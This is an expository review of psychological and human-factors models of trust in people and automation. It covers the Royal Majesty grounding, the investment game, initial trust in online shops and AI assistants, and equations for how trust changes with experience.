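# Trust Models from Psychology and Human-Computer Interaction, and Their Use in Studying AI Systems

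## What trust is, and how it differs from trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers who study trust in technology ask how people come to depend on machines they cannot fully check, and when they are right to do so. They work in psychology, information systems and human factors engineering (the study of how people work with machines). Most of their concepts come from older work on trust between people, which distinguishes a *trustor*, the one who trusts, from a *trustee*, which may be a person, an organisation or a system. Researchers also separate three things that everyday speech loosely calls "trust". *Trust* itself is a state of the trustor's mind. *Trustworthiness* depends on the trustee's qualities, which it can have whether or not anyone trusts it. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on what the trustee says or does. Researchers now use these terms for AI systems too, but the terms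 date from a time when the machines being studied were autopilots and plant controllers.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. Nobody was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began about 52 minutes after departure, when the cable to the satellite navigation (GPS) antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's speed and heading with no allowance for wind or current. The autopilot could not detect the switch and steered by the estimates. Wind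 and sea pushed the ship slowly to the west-southwest, and by the board's count the crew failed to notice for more than 34 hours.

The officers had ways of finding out that the GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning. The receiver chirped for one second and then displayed "DR" and "SOL", though in small characters on a unit in the chart room behind the main console. Loran-C, an independent radio system, was working. The officers also plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so the plot had to agree with the electronic map. An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning, but it stayed silent because both now came from the same speed and heading data.

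On the last evening, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and assumed it was that buoy. It was probably a different one, marking a wreck. The second officer had the next watch. He never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported unexpected red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but did not act on them.

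The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated system first among the probable causes, which also included poor training, faults in the design of the bridge equipment, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. To explain the overreliance, it noted that the GPS had worked well for three and a half years and that the officers "may have believed" they no longer needed a second source. The hedge is appropriate because investigators can establish what a crew did but have to infer what the crew thought of the equipment.

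*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the most influential review of the subject, mentions the ship on its first page, though it gives the drift as 24 hours rather than 34. It also describes the opposite failure, in which paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. In both cases the outcome depended on people's attitude toward the equipment as well as on the equipment itself, so researchers needed a definition of that attitude.

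### Two definitions

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) provides the standard definition of trust in organisational research, which is one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness is based on the expectation that the other party will do a particular thing that matters to the trustor, and it must hold whether or not the trustor can monitor or control the other party.

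Being vulnerable here means having something to lose. A supervisor who gives an employee an important account will suffer if the employee mishandles it. If nothing were at stake, the supervisor would not need to trust the employee. Mayer and colleagues use this condition to distinguish trust from similar concepts. Staff can predict that a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news will do so again, so they will not risk bringing him any. Someone may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. He risks little, so his cooperation is not evidence of trust. A farmer who plants a crop takes a real risk on the rain, but he does not trust the weather, because he is not making himself vulnerable to another party.

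The last condition in this definition implies uncertainty without naming it, because a trustor who could watch and correct everything the trustee did would have little to be uncertain about.

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when that individual is uncertain and vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a piece of automation. Vulnerability again comes from dependence, so trust is not involved if the trustor does not need the trustee for any goal. This definition makes uncertainty explicit, and with machines, uncertainty commonly comes from complexity. A ship's officer cannot work out what the receiver, the autopilot and the map display are each doing at every moment. Trust guides him where a complete understanding is impractical and no written procedure covers the situation.

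The two definitions differ most over who can be a trustee. Mayer and colleagues had in mind a party whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition. Read strictly, their definition excludes a GPS receiver, just as it excludes the farmer's rain. Lee and See drop the volition requirement, though philosophers with a stricter sense of trust dispute this. Lee and See's definition is more useful for studying machines because it leaves open how much a trustee must resemble a person before anyone's attitude to it counts as trust.

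### Belief, attitude, intention, behaviour

By the mid-1990s the word "trust" had become hard to use in research. In *The Meanings of Trust* (1996), McKnight and Chervany sorted the definitions in sixty books and articles. Some authors meant a belief about another person, some a behaviour, some a lasting personality trait, and some a property of institutions such as banking regulation. Thirty-six of the sixty works used more than one kind of definition. Studies that define trust differently do not confirm each other's results. For example, one study might find that people with trusting personalities cooperate more, and another that people protected by good regulation do.

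Lee and See organise these ideas using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, then intentions, then behaviour. People form beliefs from experience and other information. An attitude is an evaluation of those beliefs that involves feeling as well as judgement. It disposes a person towards an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. On the Royal Majesty, the sequence would run roughly as follows. An officer believes that the GPS has been accurate for years, and he feels comfortable depending on it. He intends to plot from it and keep Loran-C for emergencies. On the hour, he copies down the GPS coordinates.

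Lee and See place trust at the second step, the attitude, and reliance at the last, because trust is only one of several influences on what an operator does. Workload, awareness of the situation and the operator's confidence in his own skill also matter. If a researcher defined trust as the act of switching the automation on, an overworked operator who switched it on just to free his hands would count as trusting it, and the researcher could not separate the effect of trust from that of workload. A drawback of treating trust as an attitude is that nobody can observe it directly.

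Mayer and colleagues similarly distinguish being willing to take a risk from taking it. A person can trust without risking anything, because the risk comes only with acting on that trust. In their model, the trustor compares their trust in the trustee with the risk they perceive in the situation, and acts only if the trust is greater. Perceived risk covers factors outside the relationship, such as the size of the possible loss. A manager may therefore delegate a small account to an employee but not a large one, even though the manager's trust in the employee is the same in both cases.

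Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and they classify the "willingness" to be vulnerable in Mayer and colleagues' definition as an intention, which comes one step later. The two definitions are closer than this suggests, because Mayer and colleagues also call that willingness an "attitude". Under both definitions, trust comes before the act and can exist without it.

Reliance can exist without trust, too. For example, a physician on night duty in a small hospital may have only an AI system to read scans. She thinks it makes too many mistakes, but she has no colleague to ask and the patient cannot wait, so she acts on its reading. She is vulnerable to the system without being willing to be. Mayer and colleagues list a lack of alternatives among the reasons people cooperate with those they do not trust. In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues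 (2023) call reliance with little or no trust behind it "reliance without trust".

An operator in a chemical plant might trust the automatic controller and intend to use it if a fault develops, but then have to work the valves by hand because the fault moves faster than he can set the controller up. Lee and See give this as one way circumstances can keep trust and intention from leading to reliance. They add that operators may also leave trusted automation off when engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Anyone who had only a log of which equipment was in use would wrongly conclude that the physician felt trust and the operator did not.

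Experiments also show a gap between what people say about automation and whether they use it. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused. Studies of AI often blur this distinction. Benk and colleagues reviewed 1,156 empirical studies of trust in AI published between 2000 and 2023. The most cited, a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues on explaining the output of machine learning models, does not define trust. Ribeiro and colleagues asked participants whether they would trust a prediction, or recorded which of several models they chose. A person's stated opinion and choice need not agree.

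### What makes a trustee worth trusting

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of candidate qualities to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so a firm may trust a gifted analyst with its figures but not with the first call to an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do good to this particular trustor, apart from any profit motive. Their example is a mentor who helps a protégé without being required to or rewarded for it. Integrity means that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough, because a person who consistently pursues profit at any cost may be following a principle the trustor rejects. An employee might judge a manager's integrity by whether her actions match her words.

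These qualities vary independently. A highly skilled and honest mentor may have no particular attachment to the protégé, who would then be unwise to confess mistakes to him. A devoted mentor who lacks ability could damage the protégé's career. Which quality matters most depends on what the trustor needs. McKnight and Chervany point out that a patient mainly needs a doctor to be competent, and may not care whether she acts from kindness or for money. Her motives matter more when she earns more from one treatment than from another. A child depends on a parent's benevolence, but when the child is failing mathematics, the parent's ability matters more.

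In the model of Mayer and colleagues, the three qualities are *perceived* qualities. They are the trustor's beliefs about the trustee, which later authors call trusting beliefs, and they can be false. Trustworthiness, as used here, is what the trustee is actually like. On the Royal Majesty, the position data became much less trustworthy when the cable came loose 52 minutes out of port, but the officers kept the beliefs about the data that they had formed over three and a half years of good performance. Their trust was no longer calibrated, which is researchers' term for trust that matches actual capability.

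Machines have no character to assess, so Lee and See use a parallel set of terms that go back to Lee and Moray's 1992 work. *Performance*, which corresponds to ability, is what the automation does, including its record of reliability. *Process*, which takes the place of integrity, is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose*, which takes the place of benevolence, is why the designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

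The ship's navigation system illustrates all of these. Its performance had been excellent. The NTSB thought the officers probably did not understand one part of its process, the limits of the alarm they were counting on. As for purpose, Raytheon had designed the receiver in the 1980s as a stand-alone device, but on this ship it fed data to an autopilot made by another company, STN Atlas. The receiver marked its data as invalid when it lost the satellites. STN Atlas had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark, because its designers did not expect a GPS receiver to send anything but satellite positions. The officers seem to have based their trust almost entirely on performance, and the system's good record could not have revealed a fault in how the two devices worked together.

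The parallel between trust in people and trust in machines is weakest for benevolence. Lee and See acknowledge that automation has no intentions of its own, so they appeal to the intentions of its designers and to users' tendency to read motives into machines that talk. But a designer's general purpose is a poor substitute for goodwill toward a particular person, such as a mentor's attachment to a protégé. The relationship is also one-sided, because the kind of machine Lee and See discuss forms no opinion of its user, whereas two people who work together each know that the other is forming an opinion of them.

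An experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues, which Lee and See describe, suggests that people delegate to machines and to other people on different grounds. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some knew they were handing it to an automatic controller, while others thought they were handing it to another operator, though the same controller did the work. Participants' trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when they believed the partner was a machine. When they believed it was a person, the decision also depended on how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared. *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) also used a simulated process plant. It found that models of trust between people capture some important aspects of trust in machines, and that operators' ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent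 they thought the automation was.

### Two lines of research

These models come from two research communities that studied different problems. In organisational research, interest in trust grew in the 1990s as firms moved to self-directed teams. Mayer and colleagues noted that managers could no longer watch everyone, so trust had to partly replace supervision. McKnight and Chervany, at a school of management, extended this research towards information systems, where researchers wanted to know why people would deal with an unfamiliar online seller. They studied initial trust, the trust people have before any experience of the trustee. Human factors researchers began with control rooms, where automation was turning operators from active controllers into supervisors. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) opens with this change. Lee and See recount that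 Thomas Sheridan had argued as early as 1975 that trust might govern people's dealings with automation as well as with each other. Research on AI draws on both communities. Benk and colleagues mapped which journals the AI studies cite together and found a human factors group, a management and technology group, and a computer science group. About 26 per cent of the studies cite Lee and See, and 14.5 per cent cite Mayer and colleagues, whose article AI researchers seldom used before 2012.

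## Initial trust: why people trust before they have experience

*Initial trust* is the trust people have in someone or something before they have any experience with it. The officers of the Royal Majesty had used their GPS receiver for three and a half years before it failed, but people often have to depend on a doctor they have just met, a shop they have found online, or software they installed a minute ago. Several influential theories implied that initial trust is low, because they held that trust grows as two parties deal with each other and nothing goes wrong. Economists who treated trust as a calculation of gains and losses also expected it to start low, because a stranger often has no incentive to behave well.

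*Initial trust formation in new organizational relationships* (McKnight, Cummings and Chervany, 1998) pointed to evidence that did not fit the view that trust builds up through experience. Roderick Kramer had surveyed MBA students who did not know each other and found that they trusted each other highly. Three economists had watched people hand money to strangers with no assurance of getting any back. The paper proposed a model of where this early trust comes from, and researchers later applied the model to websites and software.

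### The investment game

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the experiment with money in 1995. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a handbook summary, describes the design. Undergraduates at the University of Minnesota played in 32 pairs, and each player started with $10. The first player could send any part of this to the second, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The second player then decided how much of the tripled money to send back. Each pair played once and anonymously, so nobody had a reputation to protect, a contract to enforce or a punishment to fear. If both players cared only about their own money, and each knew this of the other, the second would keep everything, and the first would foresee this and send nothing.

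Of the 32 first players, 30 sent something. The average amount sent was $5.16, and five players sent the whole $10. Of the 28 second players who received more than $3, twelve sent back a dollar or nothing, and about as many sent back more than their partner had given up. On average, first players lost about 50 cents.

The experimenters then gave 28 new pairs a report of what the first 32 had done. The new first players could see that many second players had kept the money, but they still sent about as much as before, $5.36 on average. This time they made a profit, getting back $6.46. FORRT's *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that Ortmann and colleagues replicated the result in 2000, after changing how they presented the information and prompting players to think strategically.

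It is less clear that the first players were showing trust. *Reciprocal Motives* points out that a first player may be generous and expect nothing back. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that people who saw the game purely as an investment would "keep making bad investments", since the return across many such experiments is about zero. Players probably sent some of the $5.16 out of kindness. They also knew they were dealing with other students at their own university, so they were not complete strangers. The game removed contracts, reputations and penalties, but it left people's general attitude to others and their sense of belonging to the same group. Both are sources of trust in the 1998 model.

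### The parts of the 1998 model

The model's last two steps are familiar from the previous section. A patient seeing a hospital doctor for the first time forms *trusting beliefs* about his ability, benevolence and integrity (the 1998 version adds predictability), and these lead to a *trusting intention*, a willingness to depend on him. The rest of the model concerns how she can form such beliefs about someone she has just met. *Trust in Initial Encounters* (Johansen, 2007), a dissertation that reviews this research, sorts the sources of these beliefs into traits of the trustor, features of the situation, and mental shortcuts.

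The relevant trait is *disposition to trust*, which McKnight and colleagues divide in two. *Faith in humanity* is the belief that people in general are trustworthy. A patient who has it will tend to think well of this doctor too. *Trusting stance* is a willingness to depend on people regardless of what one believes about them. A patient without a high opinion of doctors may still have found that she does better by going along with them until one lets her down. Her stance affects her intention directly rather than through her beliefs, so two patients may follow the same advice equally readily while only one of them thinks the doctor is good. Disposition should matter most when the trustor has little else to go on. Johansen cites a finding by Gill and colleagues that people's general tendency to trust shows up in ambiguous situations, while clear cues tend to mask it.

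*Institution-based trust* comes from the situation. One form is *structural assurance*, the belief that regulations, guarantees and legal remedies make it safe to go ahead. The patient knows that the state licenses doctors and that she could sue. The other is *situational normality*, the sense that everything is as it should be. The waiting room looks as she expects, a nurse takes her blood pressure, and the doctor asks the usual questions. Neither form depends on this particular doctor, so she would extend the same trust to whoever was on duty.

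Most of the mental shortcuts involve putting the trustee in a category. In *unit grouping*, the trustor sees the trustee as a member of her own group, as the Minnesota students may have done. In *reputation categorisation*, she relies on what others say about him. In *stereotyping*, she infers his qualities from his profession, age, sex or accent, which may be unrelated to them.

The model's last shortcut, the *illusion of control*, comes from work by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who found that people take small actions to convince themselves that they control outcomes that are really due to chance. The patient asks the doctor a couple of questions, he answers pleasantly, and she feels that she has checked him, even though she could not have told a good answer from a bad one. In the model, this feeling only strengthens the trust she already has from her faith in people, the categories she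 places him in and the safeguards around her.

Little of this is information about the trustee. In Mayer and colleagues' model, the trustor learns about a particular person and revises her beliefs as she goes. In the 1998 model, she brings most of her trust with her, so it can be badly wrong from the start. How wrong it is depends on its source. A medical licence is decent evidence of competence because incompetent people have trouble getting one, but they can easily have a reassuring voice.

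Johansen's main objection is that these sources fail when trust matters most. For example, suppose a firm hires a consultant to reorganise it. The contract and the norms of the profession give the management, as the client, reason to trust the consultant, but they give an employee none, because her interests and the management's may conflict. She needs to know whether the consultant cares what happens to her. Johansen proposes that people are content with a reliable performance of a role when risk is low, but look for signs of personal goodwill when it is high. This is a theory rather than a finding, but it does identify a gap in structural assurance, which helps only if the safeguards protect the person doing the trusting.

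### Fragile and robust initial trust

McKnight and colleagues argue that high initial trust may be fragile or robust. The more it rests on assumptions, the more fragile it is, especially when the stakes are high, because people then pay closer attention. It is more robust when several sources support it. A patient who trusts her doctor only because a friend praised him may stop trusting him if the friend changes her mind. If she also thinks well of people and has confidence in the licensing system, she still has reasons to trust him. People also tend to notice what fits their existing beliefs and explain away what does not, which protects even poorly founded trust.

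Campagna, Mislin and colleagues observe in *The (mostly) robust influence of initial trustworthiness beliefs on subsequent behaviors and perceptions* that some research predicts that first beliefs about trustworthiness fade quickly, while other research predicts that they last.

Two surveys give some support to the view that initial trust is fragile. McKnight and Liu (2013), in *An Empirical Test of How Events Turn the Cognitive Gears of Trust*, asked 422 students about one of four products, most of which were new to them: Apple's voice assistant Siri, Google's driverless car, a TomTom GPS and Ford's in-car system SYNC. The students rated their trust before reading eight short news items, half of them favourable, and again after each item. Trust changed least for Siri, the product they considered least risky. McKnight, Liu and Kim (2016), in *Lifting Vendor Loyalty Through Trust*, repeated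 the exercise with 1,766 students and added Facebook. Trust at the start correlated at only 0.40 with trust after the eight items, and people new to a product changed their minds more than those who knew it. Some of that instability may be noise, because the researchers measured trust with a single question, but the mix of good and bad news still changed which students trusted the product.

### Online shops and new information systems

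The 1998 model was about people in organisations, but first-time customers of online shops also had to decide whether to trust someone they had no experience with. They could not see the seller or handle the goods, and many worried that someone would steal their card details. *The impact of initial consumer trust on intentions to transact* (McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar, 2002) tested a version of the model on a made-up legal advice website, to see whether people would follow the site's advice, give it personal information and buy from it. People trusted the site more if they thought the web was a safe place to do business (structural assurance), the vendor had a good reputation, and the site was well made. Reputation and site quality had larger effects than structural assurance. *Developing and Validating Trust Measures for e-Commerce*, by the same researchers, provides questionnaire scales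 for the model's parts.

The 1998 model does not include site quality, though it does resemble situational normality. Site quality is weak evidence of a law firm's competence, because a well-made website indicates that the firm hired a good designer but not whether its lawyers are competent. It influences visitors because the website is the only part of the firm they can examine.

Shops also tried to create structural assurance by displaying a seal from a privacy organisation or an industry association. *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals* (McKnight, Kacmar and Choudhury, 2004) found that these seals did little for initial trust, and that the quality of the site took over as an influence once people began to explore it. A general belief that the web is safe did increase trust. Perhaps the seals had little effect because visitors did not notice them or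 did not know what they certified.

Institution-based trust persists after people gain some experience. Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003), in *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, studied repeat customers and found that safety mechanisms and a familiar kind of interface still contributed to trust. *Two Worlds of Trust for Potential E-Commerce Users*, however, starts from the idea that distrust takes effort. It proposes that a new visitor who has decided a site is "trustworthy enough" stops thinking about trust and considers only whether the site is useful or attractive. On this view, initial trust works as a threshold, and raising trust above it has no effect on whether the visitor returns.

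In 2008 Li, Hess and Valacich applied the model to a new information system instead of a vendor, surveying 443 people about a national identity system. People held more favourable beliefs about the system if they thought it had a good reputation, expected to gain from it, thought others important to them approved of it, or found the organisation behind it normal and in order. Disposition to trust and institution-based trust in the technology itself, two central parts of the 1998 model, had no significant effect. One explanation is that people already had opinions about the government behind the identity system, so they relied less on their general outlook. That would fit the finding that disposition matters most when cues are scarce.

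### Swift trust and trust transfer

Two related ideas developed alongside the 1998 model. The first is *swift trust*, the name Meyerson, Weick and Kramer gave in 1996 to the trust that appears almost at once in temporary teams. Members of such a team may have a few weeks to finish a project and no time to get to know each other, so they judge each other by role, such as accountant or engineer, and assume that each person can do their job.

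*Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* (Robert, Dennis and Hung, 2009) tested this with written descriptions of possible teammates. Participants first learned a teammate's characteristics and later read how he had behaved, and the study measured their trust after each step. At first, trust depended mainly on the participant's own disposition and on whether the teammate seemed to be the same kind of person. Once participants knew about his behaviour, the effects of swift trust declined and they judged him mainly by the ability, integrity and benevolence he had shown. This is good evidence for the order of events in the 1998 model, at least for teammates described in writing. According to the paper, the first judgement is often "wildly inaccurate" but still affects how people interpret what they see next.

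*Trust transfer* occurs when people extend their trust from something they know to something unfamiliar that they connect with it. Unlike reputation, which is what people in general say about a trustee, transfer depends on the trustor seeing a link between two particular things. Stewart (2003), in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, studied how a link from a trusted website affects trust in the site it leads to. In Stewart's model, people transfer trust across the link if the two organisations seem similar and seem to deal with each other. Customers may also extend their trust in physical shops to a company's website if the company has a high-street shop.

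### Opening an AI assistant for the first time

Suppose a tenant uses an AI assistant for the first time to ask what she can do about a landlord who has kept her deposit. She is in nearly the same position as the visitors to the made-up legal site in 2002, except that she gets an answer written for her. Researchers were studying automated advisers well before chatbots. In *Attributions of Trust in Decision Support Technologies*, Wang and Benbasat (2008) extended theories of trust between people to programs that recommend products to online shoppers, and identified six reasons why users trust or distrust these programs early on.

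The tenant's trust will probably not start near zero. In McKnight and Liu's survey, the students asked about Google's driverless car had never used one, yet they rated their trust in it at 5.7 out of 10 on average. Siri got 7.3, about the same as the TomTom GPS. The driverless car figure may be slightly high, because the researchers deliberately put the students most loyal to Google in that group. But the puzzle of 1998, that people trust before they have experience, seems to arise with AI products too.

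Reputation has the best support of any part of the model in the 2016 survey. Among the 1,766 students surveyed, initial trust in a product had a correlation of 0.45 with its reputation and −0.36 with how risky they thought it was, but only 0.04 with loyalty to the company that made it. The low correlation with loyalty may not count against trust transfer, in which people who like a company trust whatever it makes. The loyalty question asked whether people would buy from anyone else, and a loyal customer may not think the company especially honest. Some of the products were not AI, and a correlation cannot show whether reputation creates trust. *Trust Change in Information Technology Products* (McKnight, Liu and Pentland, 2020) later found that reputation and most other perceptions of a technology did not predict how trust changed when people read news about it. The tenant may open the assistant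 because of its good reputation, but that reputation may not keep her from losing trust when she reads that it has invented a court case.

Disposition to trust is harder to apply to AI. Faith in humanity is a belief about people, and it is not obvious why it should extend to software. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) suggests that the relationship may even be reversed through *deferred trust*, in which people who distrust other people turn to AI because it seems more neutral or competent. If the tenant thinks that lawyers care mainly about their fees and that her friends are ill-informed, she may trust the assistant more for that reason.

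One study asked 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia whom they would consult on 30 everyday questions: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a friend of their own age, an adult or a priest. Students chose adults 35 per cent of the time and AI 28 per cent. The researchers then modelled the answers to three questions on which most students had chosen AI. Students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose AI on these questions.

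This is weak evidence for deferred trust. The students had to pick one of five advisers, so a student who did not trust the three human ones had little choice but a machine. She might have chosen AI without trusting it any more than her classmates did. The models also predicted poorly, scoring between 0.54 and 0.63 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper emphasises average precision, on which they scored 0.86 to 0.88. But its other figures imply that about four in five students chose AI on these questions, so random guessing would score about 0.8. The students also already had opinions about AI, so this was not a study of first use. The idea may still be right, but a better test would ask people how much they trust an assistant without making them choose it over a person.

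The same experiment offers firmer evidence about stereotyping. On nine of the 30 questions, students chose AI about 74 per cent of the time. These were mostly factual, such as when someone invented the light bulb. For social and moral questions, students mainly chose people. They seem to have acted on a preconception of what machines are good at before seeing any answers. The tenant's question is part fact and part judgement, so her stereotype may lead her to ask the assistant but not help her decide which part of its answer to rely on.

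Structural assurance suits AI assistants less well than it suited online shops. Shoppers mainly feared losing money or card details, which refunds and encryption addressed directly. An AI assistant may have a privacy policy and a regulator, but these protect the tenant's data. They do not make the advice correct, and nobody will refund her deposit if it is wrong. This resembles Johansen's case of the consultant, in which real safeguards protected something other than what the trustor needed. The tenant may still trust the assistant more because of the policy and the regulator if she does not ask what they cover. This is an inference from the research on shops, where seals had little effect and a general sense of safety had some.

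Situational normality should be easy for an assistant to produce. The tenant types into a box much like the one she uses to message friends, and gets a courteous reply in good English. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas cite several studies suggesting that such fluency makes people less watchful for errors. Fluency probably builds initial trust as site quality did in 2002, but with less justification. Good web design costs money, so it at least indicates that a firm has some resources, whereas language models write fluently whether or not they are right.

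The illusion of control may be especially strong with AI assistants, though this claim goes beyond the current evidence. Visitors to a website could do little except look around, whereas a tenant asking an AI assistant about housing law can rephrase her question, request a second version, or ask whether the assistant is sure. Each of these feels like a check, and sometimes it is one. But if she knows no housing law, she is in the same position as a patient questioning her doctor, and may become more confident without being better informed.

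Unit grouping hardly applies, since the assistant belongs to no group of hers, though the people who recommend it may. Trust transfer would then be the better description. The link could be to the tenants' association that suggested the assistant or, for a patient, to the doctor who uses it, rather than to the company that made it. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas describe a 2025 study of medical AI by Yao and colleagues in which trust passed from the language model through the doctor to the institution. Stewart studied the opposite direction, in which trust passed from an established shop to a new website. If both directions are real, some of patients' trust in a hospital carries over to an AI system it introduces, and the hospital may lose some of that trust if the system performs badly.

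## How trust changes with experience

Once the tenant has acted on the assistant's advice and learned whether she gets her deposit back, she has some evidence of how good the advice is. The first theory of how people use such evidence held that trust grows through a fixed order of stages. Experiments with machines have given little support to any fixed order. They have been more useful for tracking how trust rises with good performance, falls after faults and recovers, and for explaining when people hand a task over to a machine.

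### Predictability, dependability and faith

The psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed three stages of trust in 1985 to describe close relationships, such as those between couples. Early on, a woman trusts her partner because of his *predictability*. He has phoned when he said he would, so she expects him to phone again. Later she trusts him because of his *dependability*, judging what sort of person he is rather than particular acts. She can form this judgement only by taking some risks with him. In the last stage she has *faith* that he will go on caring for her in circumstances they have not yet faced. His past behaviour supports this faith but cannot fully justify it.

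Bonnie Muir applied these stages to trust in machines. Jieun Lee describes Muir's version in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). A machine is predictable if it acts consistently, and dependable if operators can count on it as a whole. Operators have faith in it if they expect it to cope with situations they have never seen it handle. Muir expected operators to pass through the stages in the same order as couples.

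The process plant experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II* examined how the basis of trust changes with experience. Operators ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and rated their overall trust in its pump, along with the pump's predictability, its dependability and their faith in it. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, followed later by dependability and then predictability, which was the reverse of the order Muir expected.

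A plausible explanation from Lee and See is that the operators had read what the automation was for before they saw it work. People in a relationship have to infer each other's motives from behaviour, whereas a new operator is often told the automation's purpose first. On this view, trust depends on the information available and does not develop in fixed stages.

Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with twelve male students in Japan. Dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout, a result that differed from both earlier answers. After the students first used the automatic pump, dependability accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in overall trust, compared with 45 per cent for faith and 42 per cent for predictability. The students also left the pump on automatic 64 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent in the original experiment. Lee suggests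 the increase is because people have become used to automation.

Another possible reason is the wording of the questionnaire. The dependability question asked how far the operator could "count on the pump to do its job", which is close to asking how far he trusted it. In both experiments the ratings also rose and fell together, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. Neither experiment is good evidence for a particular order, although predictability, dependability and faith are still useful names for what trust can be based on.

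### The pasteurisation plant experiments

John Lee and Neville Moray's 1992 experiment used a similar plant to follow trust from one trial to the next. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the procedure. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run by hand or set to automatic. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump failed to respond accurately on trial 26, but only for that trial. A pump fault appeared again on trial 40 and persisted.

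Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply at each fault. After the brief fault, trust took several trials to recover. During the lasting fault, it kept falling until the operators understood the problem and learned to work around it. Trust then partly recovered, even though the pump was still faulty. This is reasonable, because an operator who knows that a pump delivers less than requested can request more. Lee and See also report that, in other plant experiments, a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant one.

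Lee and Moray used time-series analysis to turn these ratings into an equation. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives its main part:

*Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t − 1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t − 1)*

Here *t* is the trial number, and performance is the plant's output. The coefficient φ₁ sets how much trust carries over from the previous trial, A₁ sets how strongly trust responds to performance, and φ₂ adjusts for performance on the previous trial. The full model also includes whether a fault occurred.

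The carry-over term makes recovery gradual, an effect Lee and See call the *inertia* of trust. Suppose φ₁ is 0.5 and a fault takes four points off an operator's trust. If everything then works normally, and we ignore the smaller terms, two points of that loss remain after one trial, one after two and half a point after three. A larger φ₁ would make the loss last longer.

The equation may make trust look more dependent on performance than it usually is. The instructions told participants they would be assessing "the plant's performance", and *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling* points out that this may have encouraged them to base their trust ratings on it. The equation is also linear, so it can predict trust above the top of the scale. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) compared this type of equation with a model in which trust stabilizes as a person works longer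 with the same machine, and the second model predicted people's ratings better.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Trust alone did not explain when operators switched to automatic control. An operator who has little trust in the automatic pump may still use it if he thinks he would do worse himself. Lee and Moray therefore also asked operators how confident they were in their own manual control, and in 1994 they reported that the choice depended on trust minus self-confidence. If two operators both rate their trust in the pump at 6, the one who rates his own skill at 8 will tend to run the pump by hand, while the one who rates his skill at 4 will tend to leave it on automatic.

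In John Lee's 1992 dissertation, a time-series model of trust and self-confidence, with a fixed bias for each operator, fit the data well, accounting for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. Another experiment with different faults replicated the result. Some of the fit comes from the biases, which Lee estimated from the operators' own choices, but the biases did correspond to the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

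Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid that found a similar effect. The aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew, where they were confident of finding their own way. Self-confidence can be misplaced. Lee and See also cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was modelled on their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

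The choice between manual and automatic control also affects what an operator can learn. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, put this into equations. When an operator can see how well the automation performs, her belief about its capability moves part of the way towards the truth at each step. When she cannot see it, her belief drifts back towards what she thought at the start. Her trust then follows her belief with a lag:

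*T(n) = (1 − s) T(n − 1) + s B(n) + ε(n)*

*T* is trust, *B* is the belief about capability, *s* is the speed of adjustment and ε is random variation. An equation of the same form describes self-confidence. An air traffic controller can see how well a radar performs even when he does not act on what it displays, so his belief about its capability keeps improving. By contrast, a person can learn how well a photocopier sorts pages only by using the sorter.

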